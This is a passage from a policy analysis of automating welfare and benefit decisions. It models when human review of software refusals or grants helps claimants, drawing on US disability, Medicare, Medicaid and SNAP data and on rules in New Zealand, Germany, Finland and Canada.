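| Received | 2,316,508 | 2,104,811 |
| Decided | 2,229,056 | 2,360,673 |
| Waiting at the end of the year | 1,177,974 | 885,180 |

The agency decided about 132,000 more claims in 2025, but it also received about 212,000 fewer. Subtracting decisions from new claims gives the change in the queue. Mixing the two years' figures then shows what each change would have done without the other:

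| | With 2024's decisions | With 2025's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **With 2024's new claims** | Queue grows by 87,000 | Queue shrinks by 44,000 |
| **With 2025's new claims** | Queue shrinks by 124,000 | Queue shrinks by 256,000 |

The reported fall was slightly larger, at 293,000, because the published counts don't reconcile exactly. Both changes shortened the queue, but the fall in new claims had the larger effect. If as many people had applied in 2025 as in 2024, the extra decisions would have reduced the queue by only about 44,000.

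It matters why fewer people applied. *Explaining the Historical Rise and Recent Decline in Social Security Disability Insurance* (Deshpande, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the programme's long decline to better job prospects for less-skilled men, which would be good news. But the Urban Institute, a research centre, found that claims fell 7% in the first half of 2025, and Fortune (2026) links that period to long waits and chatbots at the agency. *In the Last Year, It's Gotten a Lot Worse*, a study of barriers to disability benefits, also raises the possibility that people found it harder to apply. People who give up on a chatbot before finishing their applications shorten the queue without getting a faster decision.

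The increase in decisions is harder to explain. *Social Security Cuts Backlog of Disability Claims by 30%* (Gore, 2026) reports that the agency says it turned medical files into searchable text, put its disability work under one manager and had states share their caseloads. Only the first of these changes involves software, and it helps people make decisions rather than replacing them. The agency planned to expand its AI tool for reading medical files, and to add AI summaries to it, in 2026 and 2027.

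The number of claims state offices decided per worker did rise, from 246 to 276 a year. But that figure includes cases completed with federal help, according to the Social Security Administration's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals*. Many of the examiners hired after the pandemic had also finished their training by then, which would have raised output without any new software.

A refusal shortens the queue as much as an approval does. In 2025 the agency decided 8% more claims than a year earlier, but its approval rate fell from 38.7% to 36%, according to Midwest Disability's *Social Security is Denying More Claims* (2025), a law firm's summary of Urban Institute data. Those figures imply that it approved about 812,000 people in each period, so nearly all of the net increase in decisions came from refusals. The refusals may have been correct, since the agency's internal checks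 found that 97.8% of first decisions were accurate. Still, if a faster system pays no more people than before, it has helped claimants less than the shorter queue suggests.

Some of the waiting also moved to later stages. Requests to reconsider a refusal rose by 14% in fiscal year 2025. The number of people waiting on first claims fell by 25%, but the total waiting on first claims, reconsiderations and hearings fell by 13%.

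In 2026, the average time for a first decision fell to 40 days below its 2024 level, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). But IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026) reports that the queue had grown again to 911,000 by 30 September, and that the number of people waiting for a hearing had risen from about 281,000 to 358,000 in a year. The faster decisions are a real improvement, though part of it probably came from starting the year with a shorter queue.

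The Social Security Administration cut its own staff over the same period, from 56,645 full-time permanent employees in 2024 to 48,430 by April 2026, according to figures it sent to a senator. Those totals exclude the state employees who make most first decisions, so the cuts don't show that software replaced the people who decide claims.

### Looking for a measured gain in speed

Supporters of automation need measured cases of software getting money to people sooner, but good examples are scarce. One state claimed that its AI system had taught itself the eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month, but Ho and colleagues treat such projects as largely unexamined experiments. The speed alone doesn't show that the system worked well, because an agency can clear a backlog quickly if nobody checks the decisions.

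The best-documented recent gain in speed is at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which compensates people disabled by military service. It says it cut the time to process a claim by 46% between January 2025 and late 2026, and it completed a record 3.11 million claims in fiscal year 2026. Keller (2026), in *VA says it processed a record 3.11 million disability compensation claims*, adds that the average claim took 69.2 days in October and that the department put its accuracy at nearly 94%, the highest in three years. So an agency can apparently become much faster without becoming less accurate.

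We don't know how much of this came from automation, because the department's announcement does not separate the effects of software from those of staffing or other changes. The department's accuracy figure may also miss some errors. In July 2026 a GAO official told Congress about gaps in the department's oversight of the contractors who examine veterans, according to Legis1 (2026). If a contractor overlooks a back injury, a reviewer can apply the rules correctly to the examination report and still refuse a veteran who qualifies.

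In another promising example, the SSA sent out 3.1 million payments worth $17 billion, five months ahead of schedule, after Congress increased some retired public workers' benefits. This work suits software well because it mostly involves recalculating benefits for people the agency already pays. Staff still had to complete some of the cases, however, and finishing ahead of schedule doesn't show that automation was faster than a comparable manual process.

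Automation can also save time without making the decision. The US Department of Labor has identified an effective way to reduce backlogs in unemployment benefits, which is to use software that sends routine questions to employers and mails appeal decisions. If tasks like these cause most of the delay, an agency can automate them to remove that delay and still have an official decide every claim.

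Faster but less accurate first decisions may not shorten waits overall, because eligible claimants who are wrongly refused must appeal or go without the money. In fiscal year 2025, disability claimants waited an average of 241 days for a reconsideration and 284 days for a hearing, or 525 days for someone who needed both. Suppose new software saves each of 100 eligible claimants 40 days on the first decision, or 4,000 days in total, but wrongly refuses eight more of them than before. If all eight go through both stages before they win, they wait an extra 4,200 days in total, which is more than the software saved.

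### Whether more staff would be a better remedy

People who defend human review often reply that governments cause the delays by underfunding their offices. There is good evidence for this. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Disability Determination Service's 21 Percent Productivity Decrease* (2025) reports that the average disability claim took 121 days in 2019 and 219 in 2023, an increase that coincided with the loss of experienced staff.

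The agency's actuaries, Goss and Stephens (2024), explain how this happened in *Social Security Disability Claims Pending Determination*. State offices had almost exactly as many examiners in 2023 as in 2018, and received fewer first claims than before the pandemic. But in 2018, 94% of the examiners were fully trained and free to decide claims. By 2023 only 75% were, because so many had left that the other 25% were either learning the job or training others. Each fully available examiner still decided about as many cases as before, but there were fewer of them.

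The actuaries also projected what hiring would achieve by 2033. Each scenario assumes that offices get better at keeping their staff and that new claims rise by 18%:

| Staffing | First claims waiting | Claims waiting at all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2023 | Up 249% | Up 168% |
| 20% more examiners | Down 7% | Up 36% |
| 20% more examiners and judges | Down 7% | Up 2% |

These forecasts now look too pessimistic, since claims fell in 2025 instead of rising. Comparing them still shows that hiring makes a very large difference, but that adding examiners alone would move part of the queue to the hearing stage. Hiring is also slow. The actuaries spread it over five years, and new examiners typically need two years to learn to handle a full workload, according to CBPP's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*.

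The obvious answer to the underfunding reply is that claimants depend on the budget the government has passed, even if it should have passed a larger one. If the legislature won't pay for more officials, a law that requires an official to make every decision will make claimants wait, whoever is to blame. Anyone deciding whether to pass such a law should therefore consider how many staff the agency is likely to have, rather than how many it should have.

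That answer is persuasive, but if long queues are enough to justify removing officials from decisions, a government that wants to remove them would have a reason to understaff its offices and let the queues grow. The SSA lost 13% of its staff in the year to January 2026, and the same share of the judges who hear appeals. CBPP, a left-leaning research institute, argues that these cuts contributed to the growing queue for hearings, though more people were also appealing, so the cuts were probably not the only cause.

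The comparison also has to be fair to both remedies, because software can take as long to arrive as trained staff. California has about 3,600 separate requirements for deciding who qualifies for unemployment benefits, and Ho and colleagues report that building a system to handle such complex rules can take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The overworked officials an agency has today shouldn't be compared with software it might have in 2031. Simplifying the rules would help both remedies, and could make some of the hiring and software unnecessary.

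The reply that underfunding causes the delays is weakest in an emergency. No state will keep thousands of trained officials on its payroll in case unemployment claims rise thirtyfold, and it would be hard to call that negligence. The case for letting software pay straightforward claims during a sudden surge therefore does not depend on a legislature having failed. Alaska's food-aid office, by contrast, was short of fewer than 60 people.

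## When a human check does more good than harm, for refusals and for grants

A human check can save a claimant from a wrongful refusal, but it also makes her wait. Whether it does her more good than harm depends on how long the check takes, how often it corrects a mistake, and how badly the mistake would have hurt her. American courts weigh similar factors when they decide how much procedure the government owes people before it takes away a benefit.

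### The balancing test in Mathews v. Eldridge

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a man whose disability insurance the government had ended. Officials had sent him a questionnaire, told him their tentative conclusion and let him reply in writing. He argued that he should also have had a hearing before the payments stopped, as *Goldberg v. Kelly* had required for welfare recipients. The Court weighed three factors:

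1. what the person stands to lose
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would use up

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court decided that the government could stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. Disability insurance does not depend on financial need, so someone who loses it is more likely than a welfare recipient to have other income. Officials can also assess doctors' reports well on paper, whereas a welfare case often depends on whether they believe the claimant. The Court added that because welfare budgets are limited, the cost of extra hearings "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving".

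The second factor is hard to measure. Claimants won 58.6% of the appeals that reached a hearing, but only 12.2% of all refusals were reversed. The figure was 3.3% without the mistakes that officials corrected at an earlier stage, which typically took two months. None of these percentages includes people who were wrongly cut off and never appealed. The justices also disagreed about the first factor. More than a year could pass between the last payment and a hearing decision, and Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were all sleeping in one bed.

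Citron, in *Technological Due Process*, objects that courts using the test will miscalculate costs and benefits when software makes the decision. An expert who could explain the code at one woman's hearing might cost more than her benefits are worth, so a court would probably not require one. But if the expert found a faulty rule, programmers could correct it for everybody at almost no further cost. A court that looks only at her case counts the full cost of the expert but a tiny fraction of the possible gain. Extra hearings for suspended pupils, as in *Goss v. Lopez*, are different because each one costs about as much as the last.

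A human check on every refusal is more like the school hearings, because the agency pays for it each time. Citron's objection therefore supports inspecting the code more than reviewing each case. It supports case review only if reviewers report the faults they find and someone repairs them.

### When checking a refusal helps

A simple model can show how the quantities fit together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real programme.

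Suppose software proposes to refuse *N* claims, and a share *e* of those refusals is wrong. A wrongly refused claimant loses *H* weeks of benefit before an appeal or a new application corrects the error. A human check adds *d* weeks to each decision, and reviewers correct a share *c* (their catch rate) of the wrongful refusals.

Without the check, each wrongly refused claimant loses *H* weeks. With it, all of them wait *d* weeks, and those whose refusals the reviewers miss lose *H* weeks as well. The net gain to entitled claimants, in weeks of benefit, is:

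*N* × *e* × (*cH* − *d*)

Review therefore helps entitled claimants who were refused only if *cH* is greater than *d*. If 10% of 1,000 refusals are wrong, 100 entitled claimants are refused. Suppose each wrong refusal that stands means a loss of 26 weeks (*H*), review takes 3 weeks (*d*), and reviewers correct 50% of the wrong refusals (*c*). The reviewers then spare 50 people a 26-week loss, which saves 1,300 weeks. All 100 wait three weeks for the review, which adds 300 weeks of waiting, so the check saves 1,000 weeks overall.

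If the reviewers catch only 10% of the mistakes, they save entitled claimants 260 weeks but add 300, so those claimants would have been better off without the review. The break-even catch rate is 3 divided by 26, or about 12%. Few agencies seem to have measured their reviewers' catch rate, so most cannot say whether it is above break-even.

The software's error rate affects the size of the gain but not whether there is one. If only 1% of the refusals were wrong, the check would save 100 weeks instead of 1,000, and staff would still have to read 1,000 files.

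The harm from a wrongful refusal matters more. States must normally decide a SNAP hearing within 60 days, or about nine weeks. If wrongly refused families appeal at once and win, a check that takes three weeks must correct more than a third of the wrongful refusals to shorten their average wait. But someone who never appeals may go without the benefit for far longer than nine weeks, so the check helps most when people are unlikely to appeal.

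Cuts to an existing benefit are simpler. If the agency keeps paying during the check, the check helps claimants as long as it catches some wrongful cuts, and taxpayers bear the cost of the delay instead.

### Why grants are different

Now suppose the software proposes 1,000 grants, and 950 of them are correct. The agency holds them all for the same three-week check, and its reviewers again catch half of the mistakes.

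| | 1,000 proposed refusals | 1,000 proposed grants |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled people who wait | 100 | 950 |
| Weeks they lose by waiting | 300 | 2,850 |
| Mistakes the reviewers correct | 50 wrongful refusals | 25 wrongful grants |
| Weeks that entitled people gain | 1,300 | 0 |

The reviewers work equally quickly and equally well in both columns. But a check on grants, unlike a check on refusals, delays people whom the software was about to pay, with no benefit to them. For each wrongful grant the check stops, entitled people wait a total of 114 weeks.

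If each wrongful grant would have lasted 26 weeks, stopping 25 of them saves taxpayers 650 weeks of payments. This money arguably matters more than the delay, because people who waited will usually get their missing payments later, while wrongly paid money may be gone for good. But holding every grant would be worthwhile only if a week of wrongful payment mattered more than four times as much as a week of hardship.

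Whether to hold every grant for a human check also depends on how often the software is wrong. If a week of wrongful payment is as bad as a week of waiting, holding every grant does more good than harm once about 19% of the grants are wrong. An agency whose software is wrong that often should probably not use it to decide claims at all.

### When cases arrive faster than staff can check them

The delay, *d*, grows if an office receives more cases than it can handle. Suppose the software proposes 120 refusals a week and staff can check 100. A check takes three weeks at first, but the queue grows by 20 cases a week. After 50 weeks the queue has 1,000 extra cases, and a new case takes 13 weeks. With a 50% catch rate and 26 weeks at stake, *cH* is also 13. From then on, a wrongly refused claimant would do better to get the refusal at once and appeal, unless appeals have slowed down too.

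If the same staff also had to check 300 grants a week, they would reach that point in just over three weeks. Checking grants therefore takes time that staff could have spent finding wrongful refusals, and it also delays benefits for people who should have received them promptly.

Managers might respond by telling staff to work faster. If each check took half as long, the office could handle 200 cases a week and the refusals would never pile up. That would be an improvement as long as the hurried reviewers still caught more than about 12% of the mistakes. An agency could find that out only by testing the reviewers.

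### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the cost of the reviewers' time. If each check takes half an hour, 1,000 checks take 500 hours. In the original example, that is half an hour of work for each week of benefit saved, which looks worthwhile. If only 1% of the refusals are wrong, each week saved takes five hours of work. An average SNAP household receives about $81 a week, and five hours of a caseworker's time almost certainly costs more than that. The check might still be justified, since going hungry does more harm than the price of the food suggests, but the agency should then ask whether spending the same money on answering the phone would prevent more hunger.

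The calculation also omits reviewers' own mistakes, such as turning a correct grant into a refusal. If that happened to 2% of the 950 entitled people, 19 people would lose 26 weeks each, adding 494 weeks to the 2,850.

Every week also counts the same, though the twentieth week without food money is probably worse than the first, because savings and favours run out. This strengthens the case for checking refusals, where a few people suffer a long loss, and slightly weakens the case against holding grants for a check, where many people suffer a short one. But some people cannot manage even a short loss, and a correction can come too late. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* describes how an automated system cut off the benefits of Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana, because she missed an appointment while she was in hospital, and how she won her appeal the day after she died.

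Finally, the share of wrongful grants is fixed in the model. In practice, more people may lie if they learn that nobody checks grants before they are paid. An agency can discourage this by checking a random sample of grants after payments start, which delays nobody.

### Letting software grant but not refuse

These calculations support a rule that software may grant a benefit but only a person may refuse, reduce or end one. The rule requires a human check where entitled people stand to gain from one. It also fits the narrower argument from principle, that only a machine's refusals are objectionable.

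Many people who want a human in every decision are mainly worried about refusals. The Contrarian's article argues that a machine can recommend but should never decide. The people it describes were all refused, cut off or falsely accused, so their cases are not evidence against letting a machine grant benefits.

American law already contains part of the rule. According to the same article, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 bars agencies from cutting off someone's benefits because of a computer match until they have verified the match and let the person respond. But SNAP's merit-staffing requirement, read strictly, covers approvals as well as refusals, so states could not adopt the rule for food aid unless federal regulations changed.

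#### Benefit renewals in New Zealand

New Zealand follows the rule when people renew Jobseeker Support, its unemployment benefit. Work and Income's *Automated Decision-Making for Jobseeker Support reapplications* explains that software can renew the benefit for someone who has no partner and whose circumstances have not changed. The person must have confirmed those circumstances in the previous 13 weeks, sent in the online form on time, and either attended a work seminar or recently talked to staff about work. Staff handle everyone else, and the software never declines a renewal.

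Under these conditions, the software does not have to decide anything difficult, such as how a partner's earnings affect the payment or whether somebody had a good reason for missing the seminar.

In RNZ's *AI use for job seekers* (2025), Simon McCallum of Victoria University of Wellington warned that staff who see only the cases the software did not renew may come to regard those claimants as problems. Edmund Lai of Auckland University of Technology saw no difficulty as long as staff examined those cases afresh. McCallum's worry is plausible, and the agency could test it by mixing in some cases that the software would have renewed. If staff refused many of those, they would be treating the referral itself as evidence against the claimant.

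However, the rule is only the agency's practice. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Parliament hurried through a law that lets the Ministry of Social Development approve automated systems to make "any decision" under specified provisions, with "appropriate safeguards". The ministry said the change would not involve generative AI. Crimp's *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions* reports that Scott Simpson, who introduced the bill, promised that software would make simple, rules-based decisions and people would still make those that needed judgement. This differs from the agency's rule because a refusal can also be simple and rules-based, so software could make it.

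The Ministry of Social Development also has its own standard, set out in *About MSD’s Automated Decision-Making Standard*. The ministry must check in advance that, as far as possible, an automated process will not deny people their correct entitlement. If someone challenges a decision, a person must review it and may look beyond the facts the software used. These are useful protections, but the standard does not forbid automatic refusals, and the ministry can rewrite it without going back to Parliament.

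#### Medicaid renewals

Medicaid takes a similar approach to renewals in the United States. Federal rules require states to first check whether data they already hold, such as wage records, show that a person still qualifies. If the data do, the state renews the person's coverage without asking them for anything. If not, the state must ask the person for more information before it can end their coverage.

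In 2023, however, federal officials found that many states' systems were applying this test to whole households instead of to each person. If the data could not confirm that a mother still qualified, the system also required paperwork for her children, even though income limits for children are usually higher. Children who still qualified lost their cover when the form did not come back. For those children, the software's failure to make a grant had the same effect as a refusal.

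#### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, applies the rule in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Since January 2026, private technology companies have reviewed requests in six states for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain. A doctor who does not ask in advance faces a review before Medicare pays. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, aims to approve requests automatically wherever possible but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The companies normally have three days to decide. The pilot excludes emergencies and treatments that would be dangerous to delay.

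On paper, this is very close to the rule, but in practice approvals have been slow. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* cites a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, which reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Most of these procedures had not needed advance approval before. WISeR therefore added a new check for every patient, including those who plainly qualified, and letting software approve requests helps those patients only if it does so quickly.

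Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says its technology is never used to deny care. But officials there estimated that only 62% of requests succeeded on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Both can be true because clinicians make the refusals. The 62% figure doesn't show how many of the other requests deserved approval, since some may have come from patients who did not qualify or doctors who left out a document.

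The clinicians work for companies that have a financial reason to refuse, because CMS pays each company a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards against abuse. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, a company earns nothing from a refusal that somebody overturns, and CMS audits decisions and cuts the pay of companies that get too many wrong. Apart from the audits, these safeguards work only if somebody contests the refusal, so the company keeps its payment if the patient gives up.

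Requiring a person to make each refusal does little good if the person's employer profits from refusing. Hanson reports that CMS questioned the pattern of refusals by the contractor in Washington, though CMS's letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed. A doctor there told Fu, in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, that the programme had brought "blanket denials" and left patients waiting in pain.

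### Approvals for too little

The rule is harder to apply to the many awards that are neither full grants nor refusals. USDA's example family, with $1,500 a month in wages, should receive $679 a month in food aid. If the software cannot read the receipts for the family's $362 in care costs and leaves out those costs, the same formula gives $535. The family would receive an approval letter but get $144 a month too little.

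Most SNAP households are entitled to less than the maximum award, so it would not make sense to send every smaller award to a person. The software can make the decision if it accepted what the claimant told the agency and only the arithmetic reduced the award. If it rejected or ignored something that would have raised the award, a person should decide that point. The agency could pay the $535 immediately while someone looks at the receipts.

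This test would not catch an error in the formula itself, because the software would accept everything the family said and still calculate the wrong amount. Somebody has to test the code to find such errors, and Citron's argument applies to that work.

### Money that the agency later wants back

A wrongful grant can harm a family if the agency later asks for the money back. After six months of mistaken benefits at SNAP's average payment, the family would owe about $2,100 that it had already spent on food. Fast automatic grants would be much less attractive if honest claimants had to repay what the software granted by mistake.

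Reclaiming money is in effect a late refusal, so the rule should require a person to make that decision too. It often involves judgement. As the Supreme Court noted in *Mathews*, the government may not recover overpaid disability insurance from someone who was "without fault" if doing so would defeat the purpose of the law or be unfair. Software can calculate the overpayment, but an official should decide whether a confused widower should have noticed it.

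An agency could go further and write off any overpayment that its software caused, as long as the claimant had told the truth. That would cost money, but it would give the agency a reason to test its software properly before letting it make grants.

### Claims that nobody decides

An agency that may not refuse a claim automatically can leave it undecided. In February 2026, CMS told WISeR's New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. The same month, it learned that the Arizona contractor had not sent decision letters to any doctors or patients, according to Hanson. The Arizona company replied that the problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. Even so, patients cannot act on decisions they have not been told about. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, concludes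 from about 1,000 pages of the programme's records that delays and refusals were widespread.

The same thing can happen when a claimant cannot get through to anyone. Santa Cruz (2026) reports in *More Than 770,000 Children Are No Longer Receiving SNAP Benefits* that in Massachusetts, the share of SNAP applicants who called an assistance line and failed to reach a worker rose from 61% in November 2025 to nearly 81% in March 2026. Some of those callers presumably went without food aid because they could not finish their applications, even though no software had refused them.

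Expiry dates cause a similar problem. A New Zealander who does not send in the renewal form will lose Jobseeker Support when it expires, even though the software never declines anyone. The rule should therefore treat an expired benefit, a case closed over missing paperwork and a missed deadline as refusals. Otherwise an agency could deny people benefits without a human check by taking no action.

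When money is short, a low ranking can also amount to a refusal. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, applies the same rule to an experimental model for sharing out humanitarian aid. The model can rank households for a person to review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". If the aid runs out halfway down the list, the households below that point get nothing, largely because of the model's ranking. A person who reviews only the top half of the list won't see any family that the model wrongly placed in the bottom half.

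### AI checks on American food aid

Michigan uses an AI tool called MiCARA to check food-aid cases for possible mistakes just before approving them. A caseworker then decides what to do. Michigan Public reports that the state's health department told legislators about 1,500 of these checks had found more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, which is roughly $100 per check. The department has not disclosed how often the tool flags cases that were correct, according to Blake.

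That missing number largely determines whether such a tool does more good than harm. In the earlier example, holding all 1,000 grants made entitled people wait a combined 114 weeks for each wrongful grant stopped. Suppose a tool flags only 100 of the 1,000 grants and the agency holds those for three weeks.

| | 40 of the 100 flags are right | 10 of the 100 flags are right |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks that entitled people wait | 180 | 270 |
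| Wrongful grants stopped, at a 50% catch rate | 20 | 5 |
| Weeks of waiting for each one stopped | 9 | 54 |

Either version is much better than holding everything, and a good one burdens honest claimants very little. A flag can also help a family if it shows that the state was about to pay too little. If a caseworker can resolve each flag within the normal processing time, nobody has to wait longer than usual. This kind of software is therefore compatible with the rule, as long as a flag does not become a refusal.

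But states now have a strong reason to refuse doubtful cases. From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of the cost of food benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full. Blake cites a Brookings estimate that 35 states would have to contribute at their 2025 error rates. Michigan's rate was nearly 10%, and according to the ACLU of Michigan (2026), officials there appear to have acknowledged that the new law encouraged them to adopt AI. A state that issues $1 billion a year in food aid would save $50 million a year by moving from a 10% share to a 5% share.

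Wrongful refusals do not count towards the payment error rate. A caseworker might review a flagged application for food aid from a woman whose working hours change every week. If he approves it and gets her income wrong, he can raise the state's error rate. If he refuses it and she was eligible, the rate stays the same and the state has one fewer household to help pay for. She would then go without food aid even though a person made the decision, as the rule requires.

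Checking her income carefully would avoid both mistakes, but it takes staff time, which has become more expensive for states. Their share of SNAP's administrative costs was due to rise from 50% to 75% in October 2026, according to Santa Cruz, so each caseworker would cost a state 50% more. The penalties are also uneven. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* criticizes Congress for giving states with particularly high error rates up to two extra years to start paying.

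The number of people receiving SNAP fell by 4.3 million in the year to February 2026. Scripps News' *Trump-backed SNAP changes lead to sharp cuts in food assistance* (2026) attributes the fall to new work rules, stricter eligibility checks and administrative backlogs, so it would be wrong to blame AI. Nevada says its own scoring tool has not caused any mistaken refusals or delays, but nobody can confirm such a claim from the payment error rate. To check it, a state would have to re-examine a random sample of its refusals, including those that began with a flag, as carefully as it examines its payments. Congress could make that more likely by penalizing wrongful refusals too.

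## Designs between full automation and compulsory human review

If software may grant benefits but not refuse them, a person must still review every proposed refusal, and an office with a long backlog may not have enough staff. Other designs let software refuse at least some claims but protect claimants in other ways, such as limiting which cases it may decide, continuing payments while a person checks the decision, or testing the whole system instead of each decision.

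### Automation only where the law leaves no discretion

Germany's general law on administrative procedure lets an agency issue a decision with no human involvement only if another law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (§ 35a, in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An agency has discretion if it can choose what to do once it knows the facts, for example whether to waive a debt. It has a margin of assessment if courts will largely accept its view of whether someone meets a legal condition, as they do with an examiner's marks.

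The German broadcasting fee is a typical use. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets public broadcasters issue fee notices automatically, subject to the same limit on discretion. Most households owe the same flat amount, so the notices require little judgment.

Benefits have their own provision, § 31a in the tenth book of the social code. *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens* (Birner 2023) examines it alongside the general rule and a similar one for taxes. The benefits provision is looser because it doesn't mention discretion. It lets software decide unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and in practice the agency judges whether there is one.

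A law in the German state of Baden-Württemberg also requires agencies that automate decisions to consider any important facts a person reports that the automated procedure would miss (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2021). Australia's aged-care algorithm would probably not meet this requirement, because it doesn't use the assessor's notes.

Finland changed its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023 to let agencies automate decisions in cases that need no individual consideration, using rules they have written in advance. Software can also complete a case after an official has considered the parts that need judgement. For example, a caseworker could decide whether two sisters share meals, and software could then calculate their food aid and send the letter. Anyone who does not get what they asked for must be able to request a free review, which a person must decide.

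This design gives quick answers to simple claims and leaves decisions that need judgement to officials, so it fits the narrower argument from principle well. Its weakness is that a decision without discretion can still be wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, applied a fixed benefit formula to incorrect fortnightly incomes. The German requirement for a separate law might have helped there, because Parliament would have had a chance to ask how the software worked.

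The legal meaning of discretion is also narrower than the ordinary one. German courts usually decide for themselves what a vague word such as "appropriate" means, so the word alone does not give an agency a margin of assessment. Deciding whether a disabled man's rent is appropriate may take much judgement and still count as a decision without discretion.

### Duties that rise with the stakes

Canada's federal government requires stronger safeguards for systems that could do more harm. A department first fills in a questionnaire that places its system at one of four levels. The duties at each level come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and these are some of them in the 2023 version:

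| | Level I (little impact) | Level II (moderate) | Level III (high) | Level IV (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Final decision** | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| **Expert review of the system** | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| **Explanation of a refusal** | General, on a website | Sent to the claimant | Sent to the claimant | Sent to the claimant |
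| **Approval to use the system** | No special approval | No special approval | The department's top official | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers both software that decides alone and software that only assists an officer. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by having an officer sign off on the software's decisions, a tactic an agency can try under Article 22 of the GDPR.

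Canada's government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to improve testing and make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. An earlier draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that departments record complaints and human overrides and use them to find faults. This practice might have exposed the fault in Allegheny County's risk scores.

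Matching oversight to risk is sensible, and guidance from the EDPS (2026) also recommends more formal and robust oversight for riskier systems. But the oversight required depends on how the risk is scored. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and a system needs just over half of those points to reach Level III, where a person must make the decision. The questions about the type of decision and its possible impact are worth only 60 points. A system that scored all 60 and nothing elsewhere would get 36%, which is Level II, so software could make the decision alone. A real benefits system would score more, for instance for using personal data, but it would need about 25 points from other areas to reach Level III.

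Precautions can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for measures such as consultation, data quality and privacy lowers its risk score by 15%. A system with 95 risk points is at 56%, or Level III. The reduction brings it to about 81 points, or 48%, and a person no longer has to make the decision. Some of these measures make mistakes less likely, but others, such as privacy assessments, don't help a family that has lost its food money.

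The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that has never investigated a risk can therefore score lower than one that investigated and found it. A legislature could avoid these problems for life-sustaining benefits by setting the level in law, regardless of the questionnaire score.

### Sending doubtful refusals to a person

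An agency can let software issue the refusals that are very likely to be right and send the others to a caseworker. It then has to decide how much doubt justifies a review.

Suppose a refusal has a chance *q* of being wrong, and a review costs *C* in staff time. Reviewing a correct refusal achieves nothing. Reviewing a wrong one gains *G* on average, after allowing for the extra wait and for the mistakes that reviewers miss. The expected gain is *q* × *G*, so the refusal should go to a person if:

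*q* > *C* / *G*

Suppose a reviewer catches half of all wrongful refusals, each of which would cost the claimant 26 weeks of benefit, and the review takes three weeks. The average gain from reviewing a wrongful refusal is 13 weeks minus three, or 10 weeks. For an average SNAP household, which gets about $81 a week in food aid, that is $810. If a review costs $40, it is worthwhile when the chance that the refusal is wrong exceeds a threshold of 40/810, or about 5%. The expected gain is $162 for a refusal with a 20% chance of being wrong but only about $8 for one with a 1% chance, so only the first is worth reviewing. An agency that thinks a week without this aid does more than $81 of harm should set a lower threshold.

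Having caseworkers review only the doubtful refusals could save a lot of work. If software proposes 1,000 refusals and 100 are wrong, it might mark 200 as doubtful, including 92 of the wrong ones. Caseworkers would then see 92% of the mistakes by reading a fifth of the files, and only the people in those 200 cases would have to wait for a review.

The rule fails if the software's estimates of its own error are inaccurate. Of the refusals it rates as having a 1% chance of being wrong, about 1% should actually be wrong. A coding error can make those estimates useless. Colorado's software refused Medicaid to cancer patients because their incomes were above a limit that programmers had invented. Under this rule, it would have rated those refusals as almost certainly correct and issued them all automatically, while caseworkers reviewed files with problems such as blurred pay stubs.

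A language model may assign the same confidence to a letter it has misread as to one it has read correctly. Coded rules usually produce no estimate of doubt, so an agency would have to rely on warning signs such as missing documents or conflicting records. Somebody also has to check a sample of the confident cases, because reading more of the doubtful ones will not reveal errors in the rest.

The person who receives a doubtful case also needs the power to decide it differently. Australia's aged-care assessors lack that power, even when they refer a case to the department. Managers may be tempted to raise the threshold for human review when the queue gets long, so the agency should publish the threshold.

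### Human review on request

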